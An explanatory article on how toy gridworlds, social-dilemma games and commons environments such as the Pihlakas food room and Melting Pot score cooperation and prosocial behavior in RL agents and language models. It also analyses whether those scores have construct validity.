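# How Toy Environments Measure Prosocial Behavior, and What the Measures Mean

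## What does it mean to measure prosocial behavior in a toy environment?

Researchers often test whether artificial agents share, help or cooperate by putting them in a toy environment, a small artificial world with few objects, actions and rules, built to isolate one kind of behavior. In one such environment, two agents share a five-by-five room with a single food tile. Only one agent can eat at a time, and the food never runs out. A counter rises whenever one agent lets the other eat. *From homeostasis to resource sharing* (Pihlakas, 2024) includes this room in a set of safety tests and calls the counter a cooperation score.

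Toy environments appeal to experimenters because they can log every move, rerun an episode a hundred times, and change one rule while holding the others fixed, which nobody can do with helpfulness in an office or a hospital. But when a count of events, such as the other agent eating, is labeled as a measure of a trait like helpfulness, somebody has to show that the events are evidence of the trait.

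### Agents, rewards and scores

Many of the agents in these tests come out of reinforcement learning, a family of methods for problems in which one decision leads to the next. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, sets out the parts. An agent interacts with an environment. At each step the agent receives an observation, a rule known as its policy picks an action, and the environment changes and returns a new observation. A reward function attaches a number to each action in each state of the world. The goal is a policy π that makes the expected sum of rewards as large as possible:

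$$V_\pi(s_0) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} R(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

Here $s_t$ is the state at step $t$, $a_t$ is the action the policy selects in that state, $R$ is the reward function, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all sources of randomness. Training usually starts from a more or less random policy. As the agent acts and receives rewards, an algorithm adjusts the policy so that actions that lead to more reward become more frequent. Training in the food room took about a million steps.

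The formula has no term for anyone else's welfare. If the reward counts only food, the other agent affects the policy only by making the food tile easier or harder to reach. If the designer adds points for sharing, sharing becomes more frequent because it earns reward, just as eating does.

A language model can act in such an environment without retraining, because the experimenter can describe the environment in text. Pihlakas gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, each observation as a list of objects with their positions relative to the agent, and the model replied with one word, its next move. A growing message history replaced training. The text included the model's rewards during a practice episode of 400 steps. For the test episode that followed, Pihlakas kept this history but left out the new rewards.

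Games without a map are even easier to put into words. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tells the model that it is playing a decision-making game, that its objective is to maximize its own points, and that it can choose between actions A0 and A1. The prompt then lists the points for each combination of choices. The model answers with percentages, say 70 for A0 and 30 for A1, and a program draws the move from those probabilities. The description of the game does not contain the words "cooperate" or "defect".

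An agent's reward is the number it learns, or is instructed, to maximize. Its score is the number evaluators use to judge it. The two can be the same, but a designer could also train the agents in the food room on food alone and use the sharing counter only for evaluation. Pihlakas's framework allows a hidden score of this kind. The choice affects how to interpret a high sharing count, because an agent that shares after training on a sharing bonus has learned to collect the bonus, while sharing without that training needs another explanation.

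### The prisoner's dilemma

To measure cooperation, researchers need a situation in which cooperating isn't already each player's best move. Social dilemmas meet this need because each agent gains by acting selfishly, but if everyone does so, all do worse than if they had all cooperated. The smallest example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. The four possible payoffs are usually written as letters: T for the temptation to defect against a cooperator, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection, and S for cooperating alone. A common choice is T=5, R=3, P=1, S=0. In each cell below, your payoff comes first.

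| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| You defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other player cooperates, you get 5 points for defecting and 3 for cooperating, and if the other player defects, you get 1 for defecting and 0 for cooperating. Defecting scores higher either way, so a player who cares only about points doesn't need to guess what the other will do. If both players reason this way, each gets 1 point when they could have had 3. Cooperating lowers a player's own score by 1 or 2 points and raises the other player's by 3 or 4. Any payoffs with T > R > P > S (here 5 > 3 > 1 > 0) create this dilemma. By convention, the payoffs also satisfy 2R > T + S (here 6 > 5), so that two players can't do better than mutual cooperation by taking turns exploiting each other.

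Repeating the game can make cooperation more rewarding than defection. Suppose that after every round there is a probability *w* of another round with the same partner, and that the partner cooperates until you defect once and then defects forever. If you always cooperate, you earn 3/(1−*w*) on average. If you defect from the start, you earn 5 in the first round and 1 in every later round, for an average total of 5 + *w*/(1−*w*). Cooperation earns at least as much when *w* is at least one half. In *The evolution of cooperation* (1981), the political scientist Robert Axelrod and the biologist William Hamilton used an evolutionary model and a computer tournament to show that cooperation based on reciprocity can get started in an asocial world and resist invasion once established. Players can cooperate in this way without caring about their partners, so frequent cooperation in a repeated game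 is weak evidence of concern for others.

Language models behave in much the same way. Tewolde and colleagues tested six, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in four social dilemmas. When the game was played once, all the newer models almost always defected. When they played repeatedly with the same partner, with an 80% chance of another round, average payoffs rose from 0.07 to 0.59, on a scale where 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates. The models mostly explained their choices in terms of their own payoff. But the prompt had told them to maximize their own points, so the one-shot defections may simply be obedience and are weak evidence of what the models would do without that instruction.

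The scores from the same experiment are easy to mistake for a measure of cooperativeness, but they rank the most cooperative model last. Averaged over the whole group, the 0-to-1 score measures how much of the available joint gain the players secured, while for a single model it measures how well that model did for itself. GPT-4o, the oldest of the six models, was the only one that still cooperated in the one-shot games, about half the time in three of the four. It also had the lowest score, −0.13, against roughly 0.09 to 0.14 for the others. A negative score means that a model earned less than it would have if everyone had defected, as happens to a cooperator among defectors.

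### Prosocial, altruistic, cooperative, safe

Prosocial behavior is action that benefits others, whatever its motive. Pfattheicher, Nielsen and Thielmann (2021), in *Prosocial behavior and altruism*, give the example of an employee who compliments a superior in the hope of promotion. The compliment is prosocial because it makes the superior feel good, but it isn't altruistic because the employee is after the promotion. Rivals for the post probably wouldn't call it cooperation either.

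Altruism means making oneself worse off to benefit another, for the other's sake. Every altruistic act is therefore prosocial, but it need not be cooperative. Someone with a bad headache who gives their last painkiller to a stranger with a milder headache acts altruistically, but leaves the two of them worse off in total.

Cooperation is action that makes a group better off than it would be if each member pursued only its own payoff. Two shopkeepers who keep their prices high because each fears a price war are cooperating. Neither is altruistic, and their customers pay more, so the arrangement is prosocial only if we ignore its effect on the customers.

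An artificial system is safe if it does not cause serious harm and remains open to correction by the people responsible for it. A cleaning robot that halts when its operator presses the stop button and then stands in a corner all day is safe, even though it has not shared anything or cooperated with anyone.

Researchers use all of these words more loosely than that. Pfattheicher and colleagues reviewed 273 articles on prosociality or altruism from four leading psychology journals and found a definition in only 70. The definitions they collected also differ: some are based on what the actor intends, some on whether anyone benefits, and some on whether the actor's society approves. Praying in private for a sick friend is prosocial by the first standard but not by the second, and whether it meets the third depends on the society.

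Biologists often define cooperation and altruism without reference to motive. *Do They Know What They Are Doing?*, a study of ants that rescue trapped nestmates, describes cooperation as behavior that benefits both sides and altruism as behavior that benefits others but leaves the actor worse off or at serious risk. By that usage, a player who cooperates against a defector and gets 0 has been altruistic, though a game theorist would still record the move as "cooperate".

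The same disagreement appears in research on language models. *Investigating Prosocial Behavior Theory in LLM Agents under Policy-Induced Inequities* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines prosocial behavior as voluntary action intended to benefit others or collective welfare, and criticizes earlier work for reducing it to economic games. In the paper's baseline test, models rate their prosocial intention on a seven-point scale in situations such as donating, volunteering and recycling. These ratings fit a definition based on intention better than payoffs do, but no model in the test gives anything away.

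Papers just as often treat cooperation as safety. *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) gives the primary aim of AI safety as keeping AI systems from harming humans, and presents as safety work a benchmark in which language-model agents share resources with one another. Tewolde and colleagues call defection in their games a safety concern. Pihlakas's safety benchmarks include food sharing, while corrigibility (whether an agent tolerates changes that others make to its objectives) is only planned. A reasonable argument for treating cooperation this way is that a system of many agents may do damage if its members can't cooperate. But that is a claim about cause and effect, and nobody can test it while the same word refers to both.

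### From a word to a number

Psychologists faced this problem long before AI researchers did, and they have terms for it. A construct is the unobservable property that a test is meant to measure, such as cooperativeness. An operationalization is the rule that turns the construct into something countable. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) give the example of socioeconomic status, which nobody can observe directly. A researcher who uses income as a stand-in assumes that it captures status well enough without wealth, education or occupation. Jacobs and Wallach complain that people who build computational systems tend to treat the construct and the operationalization as the same thing. This makes it hard to notice when the operationalization no longer captures the construct.

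*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) breaks a language-model benchmark into a phenomenon, a task, a metric and a claim. For the prisoner's dilemma, the phenomenon might be cooperativeness, the task a single round of the game, the metric the share of cooperative choices, and the claim "this model is cooperative". Construct validity is the degree to which the score reflects the construct it is named after, and therefore supports the claim. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) traces the idea to a 1955 paper by the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl. Construct validity depends on context, as *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) points out. A test that works well for comparing two training methods may be useless for deciding which agent to trust with a budget.

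A psychologist might measure generosity with a questionnaire of twenty statements, such as "I give money to strangers who ask for it". 300 people rate their agreement with each statement from 1 to 7, and each person's total is their generosity score. How would anyone find out whether the score measures generosity?

One check is convergent validity, which is agreement between different measures of the same construct. The psychologist could give the same 300 people ten dollars each, let them pass some of it to a stranger, and see whether high scorers pass on more. Agreement between two questionnaires would be less convincing, because a person who exaggerates on one will probably exaggerate on the other.

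Discriminant validity requires measures of different constructs to agree less than measures of the same construct do. Suppose the generosity questionnaire correlates at 0.3 with the money passed on and at 0.6 with a test of how much people want to look good (a correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 a perfect one). The questionnaire then fails this requirement, because its scores are more closely related to wanting to look good than to giving.

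A score has predictive validity if it forecasts behavior in another setting, such as how much the same people donate to charity over the following year. A score can do this without measuring the trait it is named after. For example, a single question about income might forecast donations quite well, even though it doesn't measure generosity.

More data won't necessarily fix a bad measure. Jacobs and Wallach write a measurement as the true value plus an error. With a ruler, the errors scatter around zero, so the average of many readings approaches a person's real height. On dating websites, both men and women tend to overstate their height, so averaging a thousand profiles doesn't remove the exaggeration. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* suggests that combining many imperfect benchmarks should give a better estimate, by the law of large numbers. It will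 if their errors are unrelated. But if ten sharing games all give credit to an agent that merely happens to be out of the way, averaging their scores won't remove that error.

A prosociality score therefore raises three questions. The first is whether the evaluators count meals, points, or statements of intention. The second is whether the count reflects concern for others, a good strategy, obedience to the prompt, or luck. The third is what the count predicts about the same agent in a setting with more actions, other partners and something at stake. A better score doesn't answer the last two questions. In *EvalSafetyGap*, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) conclude from a survey of 373 studies that scores and reward signals can improve while the underlying property remains uncertain.

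## How does a gridworld turn food sharing into a score?

The food room is the last of nine gridworlds that Pihlakas built to test agents for safety. A gridworld is a toy environment laid out as squares, in which an agent moves one square at a time. The nine extend an older set of tests, DeepMind's AI Safety Gridworlds, by keeping several separate tallies of points. In the table, a plus marks points an agent can gain and a minus marks points it can lose.

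| Stage | Environment | What it adds | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Basic needs | Food Unbounded | Food without limit | Food + |
| | Danger Tiles | Squares that injure | Food +, injury − |
| | Predators | Predators that wander at random | Food +, injury − |
| | Food Homeostasis | Harm from eating too little or too much | Food +, hunger −, overeating − |
| | Food Sustainability | Food that regrows, but can die out | Food + |
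| 2. Several objectives | Food-Drink Homeostasis | A second need | As in Food Homeostasis, for both food and drink |
| | The same with gold | Coins without limit | Also gold + |
| | The same with gold and silver | Two kinds of coin | Also silver + |
| 3. Cooperation | Food Sharing | A second agent | Cooperation +, food +, hunger −, movement − |

Food Unbounded only checks that an agent can pursue food at all, so Pihlakas counts eight main benchmarks.

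### From a full stomach to sharing

Pihlakas calls the first two stages "proto-cooperative", even though eight of the nine rooms contain nobody to share with. The argument starts from homeostasis, the way organisms keep quantities such as body temperature within a healthy range. Food is good for a hungry animal but bad for an overfed one, so an agent rewarded on the same pattern has a reason to stop eating.

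Money has no such healthy range, so Pihlakas borrows the idea of diminishing returns from economics, where each additional unit is worth less than the one before. If the value of coins grows with the logarithm of their number, going from 10 to 20 silver coins is worth as much as going from 100 to 200 gold ones. An agent with plenty of gold then gains more by looking for silver.

In both cases the agent reaches a point where more of the same is no longer worth the effort, and whatever it leaves is available to others. *Research agenda for training aligned AIs using concave utility functions*, a 2025 post by Pihlakas's research group, Three Laws, explicitly predicts that agents with a sense of "enough" will cooperate more, share resources, and coexist without seeking unlimited power.

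When food is plentiful, an agent with a limited appetite leaves some uneaten. But a limited appetite doesn't determine who eats first when two hungry agents want the same meal, and a full agent might stay where it is and block the tile.

The benchmarks don't test the link between moderation and sharing either. Food Sharing has no penalty for overeating, so a full agent still gains from every additional meal. The trained agents also started from scratch in each environment, so none carried moderation learned in the first stage into the third, where it might have led them to share more.

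### One step in the food room

The two agents in the food room, A and B, both act at each step. According to the framework's documentation, *AI safety gridworlds*, the software automatically resolves conflicts over the food tile.

If A gets the tile and eats, it gains food points and becomes less hungry. B gains cooperation points, because the rule awards them to an agent whenever the other one eats. But B also grows hungrier, and it loses points once its food level is too low. Agents also lose points for moving. If neither agent eats, neither gains any points, even if each is leaving the food for the other.

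B doesn't have to do anything to earn the cooperation points. It gets them whether it is waiting its turn or walking into a wall across the room.

### How many points is a meal worth?

Pihlakas gives the sign of each kind of point but not its size. The published results allow a rough reconstruction, though.

In Food Unbounded, where an agent can eat for the whole episode, GPT-4o-mini scored 19.95. An agent that earns 20 points per meal and eats on 399 of 400 steps would average exactly 19.95 points per step. So the scores are probably averages per step, and a meal is probably worth 20 points.

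Hunger lowers an agent's score much more than movement does. The worst agents in Food Sharing scored about −93, and only hunger and movement can lower a score there. Food Homeostasis has no movement penalty and almost the same lowest score, −92.75, so the movement penalty in Food Sharing must be small. An agent that never eats therefore seems to lose about 93 points per step, averaged over the episode.

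The best result shows how much cooperation is worth. Two agents with hand-written rules scored 48.50 each on a map that never changed. Since only one of them can eat at a time, meals contribute at most 10 points per agent per step. The other 38.50 must come from cooperation, so each cooperation event is worth at least 77 points, nearly four times as much as a meal.

If that is right, and the agents also train on these points, Food Sharing isn't a social dilemma. An agent that isn't hungry does better by standing aside than by eating, provided the other agent eats, but there is a risk that both will stand aside.

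### Turn-taking, monopoly, and a corner

The following example assumes weights that fit those results: 20 points for a meal, 100 for a cooperation event, and an average loss of 93 per step for an agent that never eats. It ignores the penalty for moving and the steps lost when agents change places. An episode lasts 400 steps, as in the paper.

In one episode, A and B take turns often enough that neither goes hungry. In another, A sits on the tile throughout while B tries to get on. In a third, A would move off the tile for B, but B has a bad policy and spends the episode in a corner.

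| | Turn-taking | A monopolizes the tile | B is stuck in a corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meals, A and B | 200 and 200 | 400 and 0 | 400 and 0 |
| Cooperation events, A and B | 200 and 200 | 0 and 400 | 0 and 400 |
| Average cooperation events | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Hunger points per step, A and B | 0 and 0 | 0 and −93 | 0 and −93 |
| Total score per step, A and B | 60 and 60 | 20 and 7 | 20 and 7 |
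| Average total score | 60 | 13.5 | 13.5 |

The average number of cooperation events is the same in all three episodes, and this doesn't depend on the assumed weights. Write $M_A$ and $M_B$ for the agents' meals and $C_A$ and $C_B$ for their cooperation events. Each meal by one agent is a cooperation event for the other, so

$$C_A + C_B = M_B + M_A$$

Averaged over both agents, the cooperation count is a count of meals. Only the hunger penalty makes the average score differ between turn-taking and monopoly, and it would do so equally well without cooperation points.

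Separate counts for A and B are more informative. In the monopoly, A's count of 0 fits its behavior. But B's count of 400 is twice that of an agent that takes turns, even though B never gave up a meal it could have had. B would also get 400 if it starved on purpose so that A could eat, which would be as clear a case of altruism as this room allows.

The table does not distinguish a greedy A from an A whose partner never turned up, though the movement penalty might differ a little depending on how much B wanders. To tell the two cases apart, an evaluator would have to record what A does when B is next to the tile, or add control conditions like those animal psychologists use.

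Pihlakas presents the tracking of individual agents as an advantage over Melting Pot, a DeepMind test suite with population-level metrics. The framework does keep a separate account for each agent, but the published Food Sharing scores are averages over both agents, on the grounds that their roles are symmetric. The roles are symmetric at the start of an episode, but not once one agent has a monopoly.

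### What the agents scored

Pihlakas used random agents and agents with hand-written rules as reference points. Their scores show roughly how an incompetent policy and a good one perform, respectively. Neither kind of agent learns, and each played 100 test episodes.

Three standard reinforcement-learning algorithms come between these. DQN learns to estimate how much reward each move will eventually bring, while PPO and A2C adjust the policy more directly. Each ran with a plain neural network and with two convolutional networks, a type designed for images. Pihlakas trained every combination 100 times and tested each trained agent for 100 episodes. GPT-4o-mini played only one test episode for budget reasons.

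There were also two kinds of map. In the harder version, the layout changed with every episode, so agents faced unfamiliar rooms in the test. In the easier one, the layout was the same throughout training and testing. These are some of the Food Sharing scores:

| Agent | Changing maps | One fixed map |
|---|---|---|
| Random | −87.45 | −87.55 |
| DQN, plain network | −81.79 | −5.50 |
| DQN, smaller convolutional network | −87.34 | −29.75 |
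| PPO, plain network, separate for each agent | −89.84 | −3.64 |
| PPO, plain network, shared by both agents | −88.87 | −43.88 |
| A2C, plain network | −88.99 | −93.39 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 11.35 | not tested |
| Hand-written rules | 41.50 | 48.50 |

On changing maps, all the trained agents scored between about −82 and −90, and only the DQN agents did better than random. Scores this low mean that both agents were hungry most of the time. They don't show that reinforcement learning produced greedy agents, because by the estimates above, a pair with one greedy agent would score about 13.5, some 95 points more than the best trained pair.

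The Food Homeostasis results support the same conclusion. The agent is alone in that environment, yet the DQN agents still scored about −91 on changing maps, no better than random. They could find food, since they scored almost 20 in Food Unbounded, but they failed to manage their own hunger even with no one to share with. *Descriptions of the new gridworlds experiments*, which documents earlier environments in the same framework, classifies hunger penalties as "alignment" and points for collecting things as "performance", so an agent that can't feed itself counts as badly aligned.

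GPT-4o-mini's 11.35 is the only positive score by an agent that learned anything, but it doesn't show that the model shared. There was only one test episode, and there are no separate scores for the two agents. The score is close to the monopoly's 13.5. If one copy of the model reached the tile after a dozen steps and stayed there while the other starved, the average would be about 11 or 12. Clumsy turn-taking could produce the same number.

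### Learning a map

On the fixed map, DQN with a plain network improved from −81.79 to −5.50. An agent that always starts in the same room can learn a route, such as two squares left and one up, without learning to look for the food or to look for the other agent and wait. The route is useless in an unfamiliar room, but if the agent had learned to share, it should still have shared there.

Even on the fixed map, it's unclear how much sharing took place. Under the assumed weights, 100 pairs would average −5.50 if one agent monopolized the tile in 82 of them and both agents starved in the other 18, without any pair taking turns. Many other mixtures would give the same average, but Pihlakas did see similarly uneven results. In some DQN experiments, the agent did notably well in 95% of trials and failed badly in the remaining 5%.

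The PPO results are consistent with a division into eaters and bystanders. Two agents with separate networks scored −3.64, and two agents with a shared network scored −43.88. With separate networks, one agent can easily learn to go to the tile while the other learns to stay away. With a shared network, both agents follow the same policy and have to work out from their observations which of them should eat. This explanation is a guess, which could be tested by checking the logs of individual episodes.

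### The random agent as conservationist

Food Sustainability is meant to test whether an agent can hold back from eating. Food tiles regrow in random places, more slowly when few are left and not at all when none are. While the agent eats from one tile, no new ones appear. The agent gets points only for food.

The random agent scored highest, at 9.04. The best trained agent, PPO with a plain network, scored 4.67 on changing maps and 5.88 on a fixed one, and the other trained agents scored about 2 or less. GPT-4o-mini scored 1.05. The hand-written rules, which should have set the standard, scored 0.64.

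Pihlakas explains in a footnote that the random agent takes some time to find its first meal, during which the food spreads all over the map. The hand-written agent uses the same rules in every environment and has none for conserving food. If a meal is worth 20 points here too, the random agent ate on about 45% of steps and the hand-written agent on about 3%.

The random agent had the most sustainable harvest, though it has no policy at all. Being slow to find food doesn't guarantee a high score, because A2C was even worse than the random agent at finding food in Food Unbounded and still did badly here. But an agent can score well just by taking the right amount of time to find the food. A high score would be evidence of restraint only if the agent had food within reach and left it there.

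### Why so small?

Pihlakas defends minimal environments because they avoid confounding factors. In a large and cluttered world, an agent may let its partner starve because it didn't recognize the partner or the food. A small room should leave fewer such alternative explanations. Pihlakas also considers DeepMind's original gridworlds arguably too simple, because they leave out essential objectives. The new environments include those objectives but keep the surroundings simple. Experimenters can later enlarge the map or add objects and agents to see whether good behavior persists.

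This order of work is sensible, but the results were seriously confounded even on a grid of 25 squares. Most of the agents had trouble feeding themselves, so their scores are weak evidence of how they treat others.

A later set of tests, *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025), has no map. Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini received a running text record of quantities and rewards, and replied with whole numbers for how much to consume. Each model played ten episodes of 100 steps in each environment. Both are small models from 2024, so the results don't describe current systems. The tests also have no second agent, so they measure moderation rather than sharing.

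In the harvesting task, the stock $P_t$ and the harvest $h_t$ determine the next stock:

$$P_{t+1} = \min\left(20,\ (P_t - h_t + 1)^{1.1}\right)$$

With a full stock of 20, a model can take 5 units at every step forever, because the remaining 15 grow back to 20 before the next harvest. In one episode, GPT-4o mini began repeating harvests of 2, 3 and 4 units when the stock was about 12, and continued until the end, long after the stock had reached 20. Pihlakas and Kuriakose interpret this as the model repeating its own earlier answers, though a score based on uneaten food would count it as restraint. Claude 3.5 Haiku, by contrast, took too much for the stock to regrow well.

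Both models could keep a single quantity near its target. With two independent quantities, they often began well but then lost control of one. The model lost 10 points for each unit beyond a 10-unit deviation from the target. In one episode, GPT-4o mini began to raise its consumption of the second quantity by 5 units nearly every time, from 15 up to 325. Near the end, a single act of consumption earned 325 points and brought a penalty of 109,840 for excess, though the model could see both numbers.

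Claude 3.5 Haiku did something similar with two goods that had diminishing returns and a joint limit of 10 units per step. In one episode, it put all 10 units into the first good on every step from step 11. By the last step those 10 units earned about 0.9 points, while they would have earned about 6.3 in the neglected good. A hint in the prompt about the need for balance improved performance but didn't prevent all such failures.

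These failures are hard to see in averages. *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes* (Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, 2025) points out that a model may neglect the first objective in one run and the second in another, so the average over runs looks balanced. The paper recommends reading the logs of individual runs. The same advice applies to the food room, where A may eat everything in one episode and B in the next.

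## How do commons games and Melting Pot score cooperation?

The food room probably rewards an agent more for its partner's meal than for its own, so an agent there can share out of self-interest. In 2017, researchers at DeepMind began to build worlds where agents get points only for what they collect themselves, so sharing brings no direct reward. The experimenters judge from the agents' behavior whether they cooperate. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) named such worlds sequential social dilemmas. In these dilemmas, agents act over many moves, and cooperating takes a series of actions rather than a single choice.

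### Greed, fear and policies

The definition uses the four payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma, T, R, P and S. A game is a social dilemma if

$$R > P, \qquad R > S, \qquad 2R > T + S$$

and if players have at least one of two reasons to defect. Greed means that T > R, so exploiting a cooperator pays better than cooperating with one. Fear means that P > S, so a player facing a defector does better to defect too. The prisoner's dilemma involves both, while two other classic games involve one each.

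| Game | T | R | P | S | Reason to defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Greed and fear |
| Chicken | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 | Greed |
| Stag Hunt | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | Fear |

In Stag Hunt, a player who trusts the partner to cooperate has no reason to defect. A player in Chicken who expects the partner to defect does better by cooperating.

Agents in a gridworld step, turn or stand still, and whether a step is cooperative or selfish depends on where it leads. Leibo and colleagues therefore treat cooperativeness as a property of a policy. They choose some measurable behavior, such as how often the policy attacks, and set two thresholds. Policies that attack less than the lower threshold count as cooperators, those that attack more than the upper one count as defectors, and the rest count as neither. Pairs of policies then play whole episodes together, and their average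 total rewards give the values of T, R, P and S. If those values satisfy the inequalities, the world is a sequential social dilemma.

### Why did the agent fire?

In Gathering, two agents collect apples worth 1 point each, and every apple grows back after a fixed delay. Each agent can fire a beam straight ahead. Two hits "tag" the other agent, which removes it from the game for a while. Tagging itself doesn't change either agent's points, but the remaining agent has all the apples to itself until the other returns.

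Leibo and colleagues treated beam use as the sign of defection. They measured aggressiveness as the number of beam actions divided by the time both agents were in play. After 40 million steps of training, agents fired a lot where apples grew back slowly or where a tagged agent stayed out for long, and less where apples were plentiful. The experimenters changed only the settings of the world, so this is good evidence that competition over apples drives at least some of the firing.

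The same paper describes other causes, though. The agents all had the same reward, apples, but those that gave more weight to future rewards fired more, probably because the benefit of a tag comes only later. Agents with larger neural networks also fired more. Leibo and colleagues explain that aiming at a moving rival is hard to learn, while picking apples hardly depends on the rival. An agent with a small network may look peaceful only because it never learned to aim. Agents that learned from a larger store of past experience fired less, apparently because extra experience helps with dodging more than with aiming.

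Results from a second game, Wolfpack, support the skill explanation. Two wolves chase a prey, and each earns more if both are nearby when it is caught. Larger networks made the agents more cooperative in this game, because hunting together is harder to learn than hunting alone. Testing only Gathering could have suggested that larger networks make agents less cooperative in general.

Some shots may have no purpose. During training, the agents chose a random action on a share of steps that fell from 100% to 10%. Because the beam is one of eight actions, an agent would still fire by chance on about one step in 80 at the end of training. A count of shots also doesn't distinguish attacks from retaliation.

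### Restraint and effort

Two later worlds, Commons Harvest and Clean Up, have several agents living off a shared resource. Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, adapted Commons Harvest from video-game-like experiments with human participants. Apples are again worth 1 point, but an eaten apple regrows only if others remain nearby. Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022), in *Melting Pot 2.0*, a reference guide to DeepMind's test suite, give these odds:

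| Apples within two squares | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | 0.025 | 40 steps |
| 2 | 0.005 | 200 steps |
| 1 | 0.001 | 1,000 steps |
| 0 | 0 | Forever |

An agent on its own has no reason to eat the last apple in a patch, except near the end of the episode, but an agent in a group does, because another agent may take the apple first. An agent that leaves the apple gives up the reward for eating it, and every agent that later eats from the patch benefits, including those that never held back.

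Clean Up requires effort instead. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) introduced it under the name Cleanup. Apples grow in a field while waste builds up in a river elsewhere. The waste slows the apples' growth and, beyond a certain level, stops it. Each episode begins just past that level, so no apples grow until someone cleans the river. Cleaning earns no points, and the cleaner has to leave the field to do it, while the others pick the apples that the cleaning made possible.

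In the seven-player version that Agapiou and colleagues describe, apples grow best when two players clean at the same time, so not everyone needs to clean. A player who stays among the apples may be a free rider, or may be leaving the cleaning to two others who are already doing it.

*SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) rebuilds these worlds to run faster. It argues that an agent's total reward doesn't fully capture its behavior, so it also counts the apples left on the map in Commons Harvest and the river tiles cleaned in Clean Up. By these counts, an agent that never moves would look cooperative in Commons Harvest, because it leaves every apple in place, and selfish in Clean Up, because it cleans nothing. Yet its policy is the same in both worlds and involves no decision about other agents.

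### Who counts as a cooperator?

With more than two players, a payoff table soon becomes unwieldy. Hughes and colleagues use a Schelling diagram, which shows what one player would earn by cooperating and by defecting for each possible number of other cooperators. Write $R_c(k)$ and $R_d(k)$ for the average payoffs of a cooperator and a defector when $k$ players in total cooperate. If $\ell$ of the others cooperate, the player chooses between $R_c(\ell+1)$ and $R_d(\ell)$, and the diagram plots both as curves. Here is an invented example with five players, in apples per episode:

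| Others who clean | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| You clean | 5 | 15 | 25 | 30 | 30 |
| You don't | 0 | 20 | 40 | 50 | 55 |

For the world to be a dilemma, universal cooperation has to pay each player more than universal defection (30 apples against 0) and more than cooperating alone (30 against 5). Players must also have a motive to defect, either greed or fear. This example has greed, because when the other four players clean, the fifth gets 55 apples by not cleaning and only 30 by joining them. It has no fear, because a player who cleans alone gets 5 apples, and nobody gets any if no one cleans. Selfish players would settle on a single cleaner and collect 85 apples in total, while five cleaners would collect 150.

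To draw the diagram for a gridworld, researchers need both cooperating and defecting policies, which nobody can work out by hand. Hughes and colleagues trained these policies in modified versions of the games. In their version of Commons Harvest, they prevented some agents from gathering apples where few were left. In Clean Up, they removed some agents' ability to clean and gave the rest a small reward for the group's success.

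The diagrams do show that both worlds are dilemmas for agents of those two kinds. But an agent that can't clean hasn't chosen to free ride. Its returns measure the reward from free riding and don't explain why an ordinary agent might stay in the field. In Gathering, similarly, Leibo and colleagues took their cooperators from worlds with plenty of apples and their defectors from worlds with few. The researchers decided what cooperation looks like before they drew any diagram, so the diagrams can't show whether they chose well.

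### Four numbers for a group

Perolat and colleagues argue that no single number can track a group whose members have mixed motives, so they use four. Suppose $N$ agents play for $T$ steps, agent $i$ receives the reward $r^i_t$ at step $t$, and its rewards over the episode add up to its return $R^i$. Collective return, which they also call efficiency, is the group's total reward per step:

$$U = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N} R^i}{T}\right]$$

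Equality is one minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of income inequality:

$$E = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i<j} |R^i - R^j|}{N \sum_i R^i}$$

The numerator is the sum of the differences in returns between each pair of agents. Two groups of four agents can have the same collective return, 100, but different equality. If every agent's return is 25, all the differences are zero and equality is 1. If the returns are 97, 1, 1 and 1, three pairs of agents differ by 96 and the other three don't differ, so the numerator is 288. The denominator is 4 × 100 = 400, so the Gini coefficient is 0.72 and equality is 0.28.

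The formula gives 1/*N* when one agent gets everything, which is 0.25 for four agents. The second group, at 0.28, is therefore almost as unequal as a group of four can be.

Sustainability is the average step at which agents collect their rewards:

$$S = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} t^i\right], \qquad t^i = \mathbb{E}\left[t \mid r^i_t > 0\right]$$

In an episode of 1,000 steps, a group that eats at a steady rate scores about 500, and a group that eats all the apples in the first 100 steps scores less than 100. The score doesn't depend on how much the agents eat, so a group scores close to 1,000 if each agent eats only one apple all episode and happens to find it near the end.

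Peace applies to worlds with a tagging beam. It is the average number of agents in play at any step. If $K$ is the number of steps that agents spend in time-out, added up over the whole group, then

$$P = N - \frac{\mathbb{E}[K]}{T}$$

These numbers can move in opposite directions, as they did when Perolat and colleagues trained a group on the commons game. For roughly the first 900 episodes, while the agents were still clumsy, apples stayed plentiful and collective return was near its peak. Then the agents became good at picking apples and stripped the map in every episode. At the low point, they collected less than half as many apples as when they moved at random.

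From about episode 1,500, the agents learned to tag one another. Peace declined steadily, but collective return and sustainability recovered to slightly above their original levels. A tagged agent sits out for 25 steps, which leaves fewer agents consuming the resource. When the experimenters switched tagging off, the learned policies were much less sustainable.

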